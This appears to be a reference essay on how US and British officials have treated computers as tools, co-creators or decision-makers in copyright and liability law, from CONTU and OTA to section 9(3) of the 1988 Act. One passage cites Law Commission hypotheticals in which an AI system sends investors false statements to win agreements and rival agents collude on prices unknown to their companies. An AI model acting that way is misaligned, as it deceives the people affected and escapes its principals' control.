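# How official bodies have repeatedly revised whether computers are mere tools

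## What is at stake when officials call a computer a tool

Since the 1960s, public bodies have had to say, for various legal purposes, what role a computer plays in producing its output. Copyright offices want to know who wrote a text, patent offices who made an invention, courts who agreed to a contract, and road safety agencies who is driving. The oldest answer, still common, is that the computer is a tool that does what someone tells it to do, and the result belongs to that person. Officials have returned to this answer many times, sometimes repeating it and sometimes changing it.

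The word "tool" matters because the law has few other categories for machines. Western legal traditions divide the world into things, which people own and sell, and persons, who can own things, bear duties and appear in court. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), a paper on how to classify robots and AI systems, starts from that division. A company counts as a person in this sense, but a computer does not. *Operational Agency* (2026), a study of how to trace fault through AI systems, explains that under current law AI remains property, with no rights, duties or liability of its own. So when a computer hurts someone or makes something worth money, officials have to decide which person is responsible for the harm or owns the result, and they usually do so by treating the computer as that person's tool.

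### Tool, co-creator, decision-maker

Under the tool framing, a computer only carries out what a person directs, so its results are that person's. When someone writes a letter of complaint in a word processor, the program corrects the spelling and breaks the lines, but nobody thinks it wrote the letter, and the writer is responsible if the letter libels a neighbour. The 1978 *Final Report* of the American National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works takes the same view when it compares the computer to a camera or a typewriter.

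Under the co-creator framing, a computer may contribute part of the creative or inventive content of a result. Suppose a father asks an image generator for a birthday card with a fox on a bicycle. He supplied the fox and the bicycle, and the program supplied the fox's expression, the colours, the bend in the road, and the other details that distinguish this picture from others of a fox on a bicycle. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, stresses that the user of a generative system keeps full control over what to do with the output. The father does have that control, since he can print the card or delete it, but the co-creator framing concerns what is in the picture, which that choice does not determine.

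Under the decision-maker framing, a computer's output or action can itself be the decision or act that the law is concerned with. An automated decision is a decision about a person reached without meaningful human involvement. The European Commission's *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?*, a page of advice for businesses, gives the example of an online bank that asks customers for their details and uses an algorithm to work out whether to offer them a loan and at what interest rate. If the bank refuses a customer, it makes little difference to her whether a person or a program made the decision.

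These framings do not rank machines by intelligence. The bank's algorithm could be a page of arithmetic, far simpler than the image generator, and still make the decision. The same machine can also fall under different framings. A language model that helps a tenant polish a letter is close to a word processor, but if the landlord uses the same model to write and send eviction notices without anyone reading them first, officials are dealing with a decision-maker.

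### Three questions in one word

An official who calls a computer a tool is usually answering three questions at once: what the machine does, who gets credit for the result or is accountable for it, and what the people around the machine must do or refrain from doing. For a hammer, the answers go together. It does nothing by itself, the person swinging it is accountable for the damage, and that person has no special duties beyond ordinary care. For a computer, answering one question doesn't settle the others.

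In the bank's case, European officials accept that the algorithm's result can be the decision, but the bank still answers for the offer or refusal because the bank made it. The difference is in the bank's duties. It must tell the customer about the logic involved, the possible consequences, and her right to bring in a human being and contest the outcome. In the Commission's example, it must also review the decision before communicating it. An official body could therefore stop describing the computer as a tool and add duties without changing who answers for the decision.

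An attribution rule determines which person or organisation owns or answers for what a machine does, and officials can write one without describing the machine. *Beyond Tools and Persons* records that state legislatures in Idaho and Utah have declared that AI is not a legal person. This rules out the machine itself as the owner or responsible party, but leaves open what the machine does and which human being is responsible. Lawyers have long distinguished capacity from legal status. Roman slaves ran shops and made deals but lacked legal personhood, and Roman magistrates let creditors sue their owners.

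Much of the argument over the word "tool" seems to involve separate questions rather than direct disagreement. *Beyond Tools and Persons* cites Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who warn that legal personhood for AI would allow "responsibility laundering", in which people hide behind an autonomous proxy. The paper itself criticizes the tool framing for leaving out things regulators ought to care about, such as elderly patients who grow attached to care robots, or agents that negotiate contracts for their principals. The warning is about who is held responsible, while the criticism is mostly about how AI is described and what duties apply to it. An official could accept both by keeping a person answerable for a care robot while recognizing that it is much more than a simple tool and regulating it accordingly.

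Even when everyone agrees that a person should answer for what a computer does, the law may be unable to hold anyone responsible. The Law Commission of England and Wales, the public body that reviews the law there, gives an example in *AI and the Law* (2025). A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products bring in more agreements, and it sends them with no employee checking. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, making such a statement to induce an agreement is an offence only if the person does so knowingly or recklessly. Treating the system as a tool would make the statements the company's own, but prosecutors would still have to show that the company knew a statement was false, or was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. They may find no employee of whom either is true.

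The Law Commission calls the result a "liability gap", meaning harm or other conduct for which no person, human or corporate, is liable. Its other main example is a household robot that, despite extensive testing, injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. Negligence law can help the family to some extent, because English courts can treat even a very unlikely harm as foreseeable and the claimant need not show that anyone foresaw the exact mechanism. But makers who took every reasonable precaution have breached no duty, so the family may have nobody to sue. The Law Commission notes that people already cause harm for which nobody is liable, and says a gap calls for reform only if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

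The word "tool" also suggests a single user in control. A hospital's diagnostic system may involve the developer of a general model, a firm that prepared extra data, a contractor that adapted the model, a software house that built the program around it, and the hospital. The hospital can stop using the system but may have had little say in its design, while the data firm, though remote from patients, may have shaped its behaviour considerably. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer could owe a duty to a drinker who had bought nothing from it, but it is still unclear what each party in an AI supply chain owes to the person at the end.

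### Automatic and autonomous

This gets harder as machines do more on their own. An automatic system follows preset steps. A washing machine fills, heats, turns and drains in an order that an engineer fixed, so if it floods the kitchen, one can in principle trace the fault to a step that somebody chose. An autonomous system chooses steps that nobody specified. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), published by Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones by their ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated.

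Machine learning made the second kind common. For much of the twentieth century, AI researchers mostly wrote rules by hand, and the same input gave the same output. A learning system works out its own way of doing a task from data or practice. AlphaGo, a program that beat professional players of the board game Go, once played a move that expert observers thought unwise but that later proved good. Its developers had not taught it that strategy.

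An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. The Law Commission gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, picks a destination, searches for rooms, keeps to the budget and pays for the flights. It might haggle with the hotel's own agent. The Commission also imagines two rival companies whose agents collude on prices without either company knowing. Agents like these are already in use in 2026. *Acting with AI* describes coding agents that restructure whole codebases, and OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on a schedule, keeps a memory between sessions and sends messages for its user on WhatsApp or Slack.

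The tool framing fits the washing machine easily, since a person directed every step. The holidaymaker directed only the result, and the agent chose the steps. Whether she "directed" the booking of a particular hotel depends on how specific an instruction must be, which the tool framing doesn't settle. Dstl notes that the same laws apply to AI-based systems and traditional ones. But when an autonomous system does harm that its human overseer never intended, moral and legal responsibility are harder to trace than when someone misuses an ordinary machine.

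Official definitions of "autonomous" do not agree. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) reserves the word for a system that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The holiday agent would not qualify, because it varies the steps but keeps the goal, and the same standard defines an AI agent as an "automated" entity. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for British legislators, describes the terminology as inconsistent and reports that many experts prefer a spectrum of human supervision. Britain's Ministry of Defence has five levels, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous", and even at the top level the system decides within goals that people have set. So the ministry could call a system highly autonomous and a standards engineer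 could deny that it was autonomous at all, even if they agreed on everything the system does. In the cases that follow, "autonomous" has the wider sense of choosing one's own steps, except where an official text defines it otherwise.

### How much force a statement has

Official documents that discuss computers differ greatly in legal force. A committee's report and a statute may describe the machine in the same words, but only the statute is binding.

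| Kind of statement | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry report or discussion paper | A commission, committee or advisory body | Nobody; at most it recommends |
| Guidance | An agency explaining how it reads or will apply the rules | Usually neither the public nor the courts |
| Regulation | An agency or minister, using powers that a statute grants | Everyone within its scope |
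| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope, the agencies included |
| Court judgment | Judges deciding a dispute | The parties and, in common-law countries, the courts below |

Even within the lowest row, documents differ. Most inquiries end in recommendations, but the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* makes no proposals for reform and is meant to raise awareness. Judgments come last because judges settle what a statute means, although a legislature can usually rewrite the statute if it dislikes their reading. A trial court's view also counts for much less than a supreme court's.

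American agencies can issue and revoke guidance faster than regulations, with less public involvement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021). For a regulation, they must generally publish a proposal, take comments, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. Guidance is exempt from these requirements but lacks the force of law. In practice, companies may still feel pressure to comply with it, and judges look at what a document does as well as at its label. A federal appeals court declined to review environmental guidance on mining permits because state authorities were free to ignore it, but did review guidance on air-pollution monitoring because, despite its disclaimers, it required state authorities to act.

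Guidance can also change for reasons unrelated to machines. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to put their significant guidance through public comment, and President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2021. A new official position on computers may likewise partly reflect a change of government, so the speed of a revision is by itself weak evidence of how closely officials are following the technology.

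An agency's reading of a statute has also become less secure in the United States. For four decades, the *Chevron* doctrine required federal courts to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine on 28 June 2024, and judges now exercise independent judgment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). If an agency and a court disagree about what a word such as "author" covers, the court's reading prevails.

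European Union legal terms can mislead readers used to American or British ones. The European Commission's *Types of EU law* lists regulations among the Union's binding legal acts, directly applicable in every member state as soon as they enter into force. An EU regulation therefore belongs in the row with statutes here, not with the rules that agencies make under statutes. A directive binds member states to a result and leaves them to write national laws that achieve it, generally within two years. EU recommendations and opinions are not binding.

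### What counts as a revision

An official body makes a revision when it departs from an earlier official position on any of the three questions, whether that position was its own or another body's in the same legal system. Depending on the question, the revision is a new description of the machine, a new attribution rule, or a new duty.

Suppose a city fines drivers for bad parking using cameras and a program that it has for years called an aid to its clerks. If the city now concedes that the program issues the fines and the clerks only post them, it has changed its description of the program but is still responsible for every wrongful fine. If the council instead makes the contractor that runs the program liable, it has changed the rule for attributing responsibility, and it need not have changed its mind about what the program does. If it lets every driver demand that a clerk look at the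 photograph, it has created a new duty, which it could do while still insisting that the program is a mere aid.

Repeating an old position about a new machine does not count as a revision, though a refusal to change can be as informative as a change. Failed bills and recommendations that nobody adopts do not count either, although both show that someone wanted a change. The revision interval is the time between an official position and the later one that changes it. Measuring it requires care with dates, because a position can take effect long after it is adopted. The EU's AI Act, for example, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first provisions began to apply only in February 2025.

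Each of the nine cases accordingly reports what the body stated, what prompted it, what it changed or declined to change, and when.

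## The first American inquiries into computer authorship, 1965 to 1986

The United States Copyright Office encountered its first machine-made song before it had any policy on such works. In 1956 Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho programmed a Datatron computer to compose popular songs. Matthew Guerrieri describes their method in *Automation Divine*. Klein and Bolitho studied a hundred of that year's hits and drew three rules from them, one of which was that after five rising notes the sixth must fall. They added three older rules of melody. The computer took in random digits, each standing for a note, and kept only the notes that satisfied all six rules until it had a complete tune. Jack Owens wrote lyrics for one of the tunes, "Push-Button Bertha", and sang it on Los Angeles television that July.

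The Office refused to register the song. The law professor Annemarie Bridy (2016), in *The Evolution of Authorship*, reports that it refused because nobody had ever tried to register a piece of music written by a machine. She adds that no statute supported the refusal, and she takes this as a sign that officials assumed authors were human. Hedrick, in a law journal article, gives a different reason, that no human being had created the song. A lack of precedent could justify only the first refusal, while Hedrick's version would make 1956 the first use of the human authorship requirement, the rule that copyright protects only what a human being created. Bridy's version fits better with what came later. In 1965 officials were still treating the matter as an open question, and in 1973 the Office's manual of practice spelled out the requirement, excluding works that do not "owe their origin to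 a human agent".

### The question of 1965

The Examining Division of the U.S. Copyright Office decided which copyright claims qualified for registration. Its *Annual Report of the Examining Division* (1965), which covers the year to June 1965, has a short passage on "authorship by computer" after a longer one on computer programs, which the Office had begun to register about a year before. In past years the examiners had received one application for a musical composition created by computer. Now people had claimed copyright in an abstract drawing and in compilations of various kinds, all of which the examiners described as the "work" of computers, putting the word in quotation marks. They expected more such claims.

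The Copyright Office also recognized that it could not refuse a work just because somebody had used a computer to make it. It pointed out that a typewriter is a machine too, and that an author does not lose copyright in a manuscript by typing it. The "crucial question" was whether a human being was the author and the computer merely the instrument, or whether the work was "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine".

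Abraham Kaminstein, the Register of Copyrights, raised the same question in his own annual report. According to Bridy, he listed computer authorship among three major problems that computers had brought him, alongside the registration of programs and the automation of the Copyright Office itself. He worded the question more carefully, asking whether the work was "basically" one of human authorship or whether a machine had conceived and executed the traditional elements of authorship. He gave these as literary, artistic or musical expression, or elements such as selection and arrangement, so an examiner could look for them in a work. The authorship in a compilation consists of choosing items and putting them in order, so if a computer did both, a human being may have contributed nothing that copyright protects, whereas a drawing offers more opportunities for a human contribution.

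Neither human nor machine authorship fits "Push-Button Bertha" very well, though. Klein and Bolitho conceived the six rules and the Datatron executed them, but nobody conceived the tune. Kaminstein's wording pairs conceiving with executing, so an examiner has to decide which counts when the same party didn't do both. The word "basically" suggests that he expected mixtures of human and machine authorship, but he gave no way to measure them. He also didn't mention the person who wrote the program, who may not be the person claiming the copyright.

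The Division acknowledged that its question could do little in practice. In many cases, the examiners wrote, an application would not reflect the true nature of the authorship, and they would register works that they would have refused had they known the facts. This fear was realistic, because the Division made almost 294,000 registrations that year, 30 per cent more than in 1956, with only about 8 per cent more posts, and each examiner was doing the equivalent of an extra day's work a week. Examiners also could not tell from a page of music whether a person or a computer had chosen the notes. The human authorship requirement therefore depended on the candour of applicants, who had no reason to volunteer that a computer had done the composing.

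In 1965, officials considered the computer merely a tool in some works but possibly not in others, even though the machines of the time were extremely simple by later standards. They set no rule for attributing authorship in the doubtful cases. The Copyright Office returned to the 1965 wording more than half a century later, when people began trying to register the output of generative AI.

### The Commission's answer of 1978

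Congress was meanwhile trying to replace the 1909 copyright statute, and disputes over computers threatened to delay the whole bill. People who used copyrighted material in computer systems wanted a three-year freeze on liability, and authors and publishers promised to fight any bill that contained one. Senator John McClellan proposed keeping the existing law on computers and referring the subject to a study commission, which became the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works, or CONTU.

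McClellan's first bill, in 1967, covered only the copying and use of existing works. The act that created the Commission, on 31 December 1974, added a second subject, "the creation of new works" by automatic systems. The commissioners thought the addition went back to the debates of the mid-1960s, starting with Kaminstein's question, which they quoted. There was also some continuity of people. Barbara Ringer, who had run the Examining Division in 1965, was now Register of Copyrights and sat on the Commission without a vote, and one of the voting members, George Cary, was a former Register.

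The other members were mostly publishers, librarians and lawyers, and the question of new works was never their main focus. Mostly IP History's *Transcribed Proceedings of CONTU* lists 23 meetings between 1975 and 1978. The commissioners considered their subcommittee's report on new works in November 1976 and again in April 1978. Most of the witnesses came to talk about software, databases or photocopying, subjects in which people had a financial stake.

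In July 1978 CONTU dealt with new works in about three pages. The commissioners found "no reasonable basis" for thinking that a computer contributes any authorship to what people make with it. They wrote that "the computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is an inert instrument" that works only when a person activates it, directly or indirectly, and then does only what that person has directed, in the way directed. The examiners of 1965 had used the typewriter to make the modest point, hard to dispute, that using a machine does not disqualify a work. The commissioners used it to argue that a computer is nothing more than a typewriter, a claim officials had declined to make thirteen years earlier.

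The commissioners relied on John McCarthy, director of Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, to assess the state of the technology. CONTU's staff had asked him to comment on a paper about who should own computer-created works. His reply of 8 February 1978, *Comments on Ownership of Computer Created Works* (Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 1978), opens with an apology for not having had more time to spend on it. The commissioners cited the letter for the suggestion that computers able to create works independently were "too speculative to consider at this time".

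That suggestion is a forecast, and it is hard to reconcile with the passage on inert instruments. The commissioners wrote as if computers were inert by nature, then advised Congress as if that could change. If a computer by its nature does only what someone directs, no advance in artificial intelligence could make it an author, and there was no need to ask McCarthy when the advance might come. If the timing did matter, the computer of 1978 was inert only for the time being, and the finding would eventually stop being true.

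#### Who the author is

CONTU applied existing law to the ownership of computer-assisted works. American courts required only that an author contribute more than a "merely trivial" variation that was recognizably the author's own, and the commissioners held that a work made with a computer should meet the same standard. The sum "2 + 2 = 4" is not copyrightable whether a person writes it in pencil or prints it from a computer, and a statistical table that shows a modest amount of judgment is copyrightable either way. The work must involve "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced".

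The commissioners thought it obvious that the author is "one who employs the computer". When several employees prepare a table together, their employer is the author under the ordinary American rule for works made for hire. When volunteers do it, they are joint authors. The person who wrote the program has no claim to the result. The commissioners compared that person to the author of a book that someone else translates. A translator who works without the required permission may lose copyright in the translation, but the book's author does not become the author of the translation.

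This was the first attribution rule that American officials had offered for the output of computers, and it had the merit of always naming a human being. In a footnote that narrows the rule, the commissioners noted that the Office's Performing Arts Section asked applicants who had composed music with a computer for specific information about authorship, and registered the music only if the applicant had "exercised sufficient control over the production of the work". A person who presses one key and gets a sonata has employed the machine, but she has made no creative effort at the time and would have trouble showing sufficient control. The commissioners either did not notice or did not mind that their short answer would make her the author while the footnote would probably deny her authorship.

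The footnote also shows that the Office had partly addressed the problem its examiners had admitted in 1965. It now required an explanation from applicants who submitted computer-composed music. But it still relied on applicants to disclose that they had used a computer, and the commissioners described the inquiry only for musical works.

CONTU, whose view matched the brief conclusions of Britain's Whitford Committee a year earlier, expected computer science to change authorship in unpredictable ways. The Commission wrote that "no amendment is needed" for new works, but it recommended that Congress and the Copyright Office "continuously monitor" the effect of computers on the creation of works, and that the Office report to Congress if questions arose that needed legislation. It proposed no deadline or form for the report. For computer programs and databases, it drafted amendments to the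 copyright statute and asked for periodic review of any resulting law.

### The co-creator question of 1986

Less than eight years later, Congress received contrary advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied technical subjects for it. A senator and four congressmen from the judiciary committees had asked the OTA how new technology was affecting copyright and patents. The resulting report, *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986), covered home recording, databases, networks and the copying of software. The OTA's analysts also discussed authorship in connection with what they called interactive computing, meaning any creative process in which a work results from exchanges between a person and a programmed machine.

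OTA's analysts observed that the machine's contribution varies a great deal. A word processor adds almost nothing, while a program that summarizes articles does something that would count as original authorship if a person did it. In computer-based interactive fiction, the reader makes choices about the plot as it unfolds. SYNGEN, a program for chemists, suggested reactions, some of them completely new, and the analysts asked in a footnote whether the inventor was the programmer, the operator or the machine. They also described programs that learned in a limited way, by comparing their rules with what they encountered in their surroundings, drawing generalizations and adding these to their rules.

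*Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1986 report, quoted CONTU's passage about the inert instrument and called it "misleading" to think of programs as inert in the way that cameras and typewriters are. The report argued that by treating the computer as a kind of camera, CONTU had assumed an answer to the question it was supposed to investigate, which was whether interactive computing uses the machine as a "co-creator" or as an instrument.

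This is a good criticism of the commissioners' reasoning, though it does not show that their conclusion was wrong, and OTA's analysts left the matter as "an open question". They wrote that artificial intelligence researchers mostly agree that their aim is to produce output that would be considered intelligent if a human being had produced it. They argued that one should therefore ask whether machines might produce output that would be considered creative or original if a human being had produced it. But many things that are not creators pass this test. Frost on a window, for example, can look like a drawing that would be copyrightable if someone had drawn it. Concluding that a machine is a co-creator requires a further premise about how the result came about, and OTA did not supply one.

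By the standard this reference uses, OTA's criticism is a revision of the official description of the computer, although it was not binding. OTA's analysts replaced a confident statement with a doubt, but they proposed no new attribution rule or duties.

### Minstrel and the *Etudes*

OTA's analysts invented a lawsuit to show why the doubt might matter. A Programmer writes a program named Minstrel and lets a Composer try it "to see what it could do", without selling or licensing it or expecting payment. Minstrel picks notes at random from the twelve-tone scale, builds them into melodies, chords and rhythms according to the Programmer's algorithm, and stores a batch of pieces. The Composer chooses one by his own taste and improves it. His changes go back into the algorithm, so the next batch reflects them, and he chooses and improves again.

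The Composer now has *Etudes for Unaccompanied Computer* and leaves the laboratory with a floppy disk, a tape and the sheet music. He licenses the recording to a record company and the score to a publisher, and he and the Programmer end up in court. OTA's analysts asked, but did not answer, who wrote the *Etudes* (the Composer, the Programmer or Minstrel), who is now the author of the altered Minstrel, whether the *Etudes* are legally a derivative work of Minstrel, and whether the Composer has infringed the Programmer's right to make works based on his program.

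In 1965 the Composer would very likely have obtained his registration without anyone raising the question of computer authorship, because the examiner would have seen only a form with his name on it and some sheet music. If she had known about Minstrel, she would have had to go through Kaminstein's elements of authorship. The Composer did the selecting, since no piece survived unless he picked it. Minstrel did the first arranging and the Composer rearranged. The notes came partly from a random process and partly from him. An examiner could fairly call the *Etudes* "basically" human, and more so with each round of changes. But she would be comparing the Composer with the machine. She would consider the Programmer, whose algorithm gave the music its harmonic and rhythmic character, only if she treated his work as part of the machine's, or as part of the human side that the Composer was claiming.

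CONTU's rule gives a quicker result, which is that the Composer is the author. He employed the computer, made creative choices while the pieces were taking shape, and probably controlled enough of the process to satisfy the Performing Arts Section. The Programmer owns only Minstrel. But the Composer may not be able to enforce his copyright, because the commissioners warned that unlawful use of a program might limit or destroy the user's claim. The Programmer had agreed to a trial, and if that trial did not cover making records for sale, the Composer could be the author of the music but have no rights in it.

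The rule runs into trouble when using a program alters it. CONTU's comparison with translation works because the book stays the same while the translator works on it. Minstrel changes every time the Composer improves a piece, though he writes no code and may not know he is changing the program. After many rounds, the algorithm contains preferences that the Programmer never had and the Composer never put into words. Both have a claim to this algorithm, which produces the later *Etudes*. The commissioners relied on a clear line between authorship of the program and authorship of the work, which is hard to draw when each shapes the other.

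One might call the pair joint authors, but OTA's analysts pointed out that American law treats a work as joint only if its authors intended their contributions to merge into a single whole, and that a court may have to infer or construct that intention. The Programmer seems to have intended only a demonstration.

Calling Minstrel a co-creator describes the music well, since some of what a listener would notice in the *Etudes* came neither from the Composer's choices nor from anything the Programmer foresaw. But it doesn't tell a judge who owns that part. Minstrel can't own it. The judge could give it to the Composer, a result CONTU reached more directly, or to the Programmer, who would then have a share in everything anyone ever made with his program. If the judge treated it as unowned, the record company would need to know which bars it covered. OTA's analysts conceded that the copyright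 system might not easily settle the rights of programmers and users if machines were in any sense co-creators. Bridy accuses them of dodging the question, and on ownership her criticism is fair. Thirty years later, she suggested that Congress could extend the rule on works made for hire to works that computers prepare autonomously. American law already allows for authors who are not human beings, since it treats a corporation as the author of what its employees write.

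Suppose finally that the Composer had taken the first piece of the first batch unchanged. Under the 1965 question, this looks like a work that a machine conceived and executed, and an examiner who knew this should have refused it. CONTU's obvious answer would still be the Composer, but he contributed only a choice and almost no creative effort. OTA listed the case among the questions that legislatures or courts would one day have to face: "What of originality in works that are predominately automated?" All three bodies foresaw such a case. The examiners at least had an answer, but nobody was likely to tell them how the piece was made.

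### How the typewriter comparison held up

CONTU's own examples of computer use included designs selected and organized with a computer's help, the filling-in of frames for an animated film, economic forecasts, and programs designed "to select a series of notes" and arrange them into a composition. The last of these fits poorly with CONTU's argument that a computer does only what it is directed to do in the way it is directed. A composer using such a program directs how the notes are selected without choosing the notes themselves. Klein and Bolitho could not have predicted the second bar of "Push-Button Bertha". Such programs were not obscure, and the commissioners' footnotes cite a book by Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson, who produced a string quartet on a University of Illinois computer in the same summer that "Push-Button Bertha" went on television.

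Unpredictability by itself does not make a computer a co-creator. A painter who flings paint at a canvas does not decide where each drop lands, but people still credit her with the picture. In 1978 the surprises usually came from a table of random numbers, which is hard to see as a rival author. The people who ran these programs had also usually written them. Klein and Bolitho wrote the rules, ran the machine, and released one melody from what Guerrieri supposes were thousands of drafts. Under CONTU's approach they had a respectable claim to that melody, so the refusal of 1956 would probably have been a mistake. Harold Cohen, an art professor in San Diego, had a similar claim to the pictures made by AARON, a program he began writing in 1973. He could not predict the pictures in detail, but calling him their author was at least reasonable, because there was no other human candidate.

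CONTU described the computer badly, but it attributed authorship sensibly given the technology of 1978. The poor description caused few problems because one person was usually responsible for both the program and its output.

By 1986 that had begun to change. Programs were products, and the people who used them had often never met the people who wrote them. *Impact of Technology on the Creative Environment*, another chapter of OTA's report, describes the new occupations that had grown up between the two. Ann Byrd-Platt had given up the idea of becoming a novelist because she saw hundreds of writers just like her, and she turned to writing interactive fiction, in which readers use a computer to make choices as the story unfolds. Taken literally, the rule that the author is "one who employs the computer" could make each reader the author of the resulting story. The commissioners would have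 replied, reasonably, that choosing which door the hero opens is a trivial contribution. But that would give Byrd-Platt the better claim to the text, and she wrote the program's side of the exchange, the role CONTU had compared to that of the author of a translated book.

A court had already faced a similar question in 1982, in *Williams Electronics v. Artic International*. A company accused of copying an arcade game argued that the player was a co-author of the display. The judges rejected the argument because a substantial part of the display was repetitive and outside the player's control. OTA called it the only case so far to deal with interactivity. The judges considered who controlled the display, as the Performing Arts Section did with music, rather than who was using the computer. The result was sound for a game in which the same ships appear in the same order. OTA's analysts expected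 the comparison with older works to fail as programs gave users wider choices. The *Etudes* illustrate this better than the arcade game does, because the user's choices there alter the program itself.

Learning programs pose another problem for CONTU's description of computers as doing only what they are directed to do. Minstrel fits that description, since the Programmer directed it to adjust its rules, but so does every other program. A description that covers both a typewriter and a program that rewrites its own rules based on someone else's taste cannot distinguish instruments from anything else, or help decide who wrote a piece of music. OTA had the stronger argument about description in 1986, and would have had a fair case eight years earlier. But CONTU's rule for attributing authorship was the only one available, and it still gave an acceptable answer for most ordinary uses of a computer,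 such as writing a letter or drawing up a table.

### Why Congress did not act

In 1978 Congress's own commission, CONTU, reported that existing law was adequate for new works. The same report proposed language for computer programs, which became section 117 of the copyright statute. In *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives*, Levine, who had been CONTU's executive director, asked a subcommittee for legislation to carry out the recommendations, but none of them called for legislation on new works.

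OTA's 1986 advice was less reassuring but no easier to enact. OTA wrote that the courts might not have to react immediately, since creation through interactive computing was still "the domain of pioneering artists" with access to enough computing power and memory. There had been few cases, and judges had decided them on narrow grounds. OTA warned that if the legislature did not settle the questions, judges would end up making policy with little guidance and less expertise. This was a reason to act eventually, but the same report gave more pressing reasons to act against people who copied programs, records and databases in large numbers. Two subcommittees, one from each chamber, held a joint hearing on the report on 16 April 1986, the month it appeared, according to the catalogue entry for the U.S. Congress' *OTA report on intellectual property rights* (1986).

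The 1976 Act made it easy for Congress to wait. Its drafters had tried to spare Congress from amending the law for every invention, so they protected "original works of authorship" in any medium "now known or later developed". They never defined an author as a human being. The Copyright Office could therefore keep refusing machine-made works, and the courts could disagree, without any member of Congress having to take a position. Nobody with much money at stake was asking Congress to legislate, which would also have meant choosing between programmers and users at a time when, as the Office of Technology Assessment observed, more parties than ever had competing claims on the system.

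Thirty years after OTA's report, Bridy could still write that the Copyright Act does not explicitly require an author to be human, and that there was "really no case law directly on point".

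## Britain's rule for works with no human author, 1977 to 2026

British officials took up computer authorship in the same years as the Americans and at first gave the same answer, but Parliament, unlike Congress, went on to legislate. The government had asked a committee under Sir John Whitford, a High Court judge, to review copyright and design law, and it published the committee's report on 3 March 1977, according to Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament.

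The committee gave computer output only a few paragraphs. It regarded the computer as a mere tool, like a slide rule or a paintbrush, though a very sophisticated one. The author was whoever had devised the instructions and supplied the data to produce the particular result, and if several people had done this, they would often be joint authors. A year later CONTU, the American commission, compared the computer to a typewriter and treated the user, not the programmer, as the author of the output. Whitford's committee allowed for both to be authors. Under the British approach, the Programmer in the Office of Technology Assessment's imaginary lawsuit over the *Etudes* would have had a fair claim to a share, because the Programmer's algorithm gave the music its character.

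In 1985 Whitford heard a case that tested the committee's view, *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post*, which arose from a newspaper competition. The Express group gave out cards bearing letters and printed grids of letters in its papers, and readers compared the two to see whether they had won. Rival papers copied the grids so that their own readers did not have to buy the Express. Whitford rejected their argument that the grids had no human author, and therefore no copyright, because a computer had produced them. A programmer had written the programs that produced the grids, and Whitford thought calling the computer their author made as little sense as calling a pen the author of what somebody writes with it. The comparison was easier to accept here than it would have been for a program sold to strangers, because the programmer, though he had not picked each letter, had written the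 programs only to make these grids.

### The white paper and the lobbyists

In April 1986 the government took the same position in a white paper setting out the laws it intended to propose. *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (Goold, 2021) explains the reasoning. Officials named three people who might be the author of computer output: the writer of the program, the originator of the data, and the person responsible for running the computer. They saw no reason to choose among them in a statute, because the lack of a rule had caused "no practical problems". A court could ask in each case who had supplied the essential skill and labour, and if nobody had, there was no work for copyright to protect.

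Ministers then changed their minds. Opening the main Commons debate on the resulting bill in April 1988, Kenneth Clarke traced it back through the white paper and three earlier consultation papers to Whitford's report, and said the government had changed "certain ideas about policy" even since the white paper (Hansard, 1988). *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025) gives the best account of the change on computer authorship, drawing on archival research into the lobbying and drafting. Lobbyists feared that the Copyright Act 1956 did too little to protect computer output when nobody had directly controlled its "conception and execution". The American question of 1965 had used almost the same terms. The lobbyists wanted a related right, similar to the protection of sound recordings and films. Such rights reward investment or performance, require no originality,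 and usually give less than full copyright. For example, a record company owns its recording of birdsong on the same terms as its recording of an orchestra.

The lobbyists had identified a real gap, though perhaps a small one. The fear looks exaggerated because Whitford had protected a highly automated product only a year before the white paper, but his was one judgment of a trial court, and the competition grids had an obvious human source. A weather map that a computer draws from the readings of hundreds of instruments has no comparable person behind it, and on the white paper's reasoning a judge might have found that it had no author.

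### What the Act of 1988 did

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gave the lobbyists protection, but not in the form they had asked for. It defines a computer-generated work as one "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". The bill had said "by a computer", but Lord Young of Graffham, the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, asked the House of Lords to accept the removal of "a" because he said it should not matter whether one computer or several did the work (Hansard, 1988).

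The Act defines a computer-generated work as one with no human author. If the work is literary, dramatic, musical or artistic, section 9(3) treats whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. This is a deeming rule, which treats something as true in law whether or not it is true in fact.

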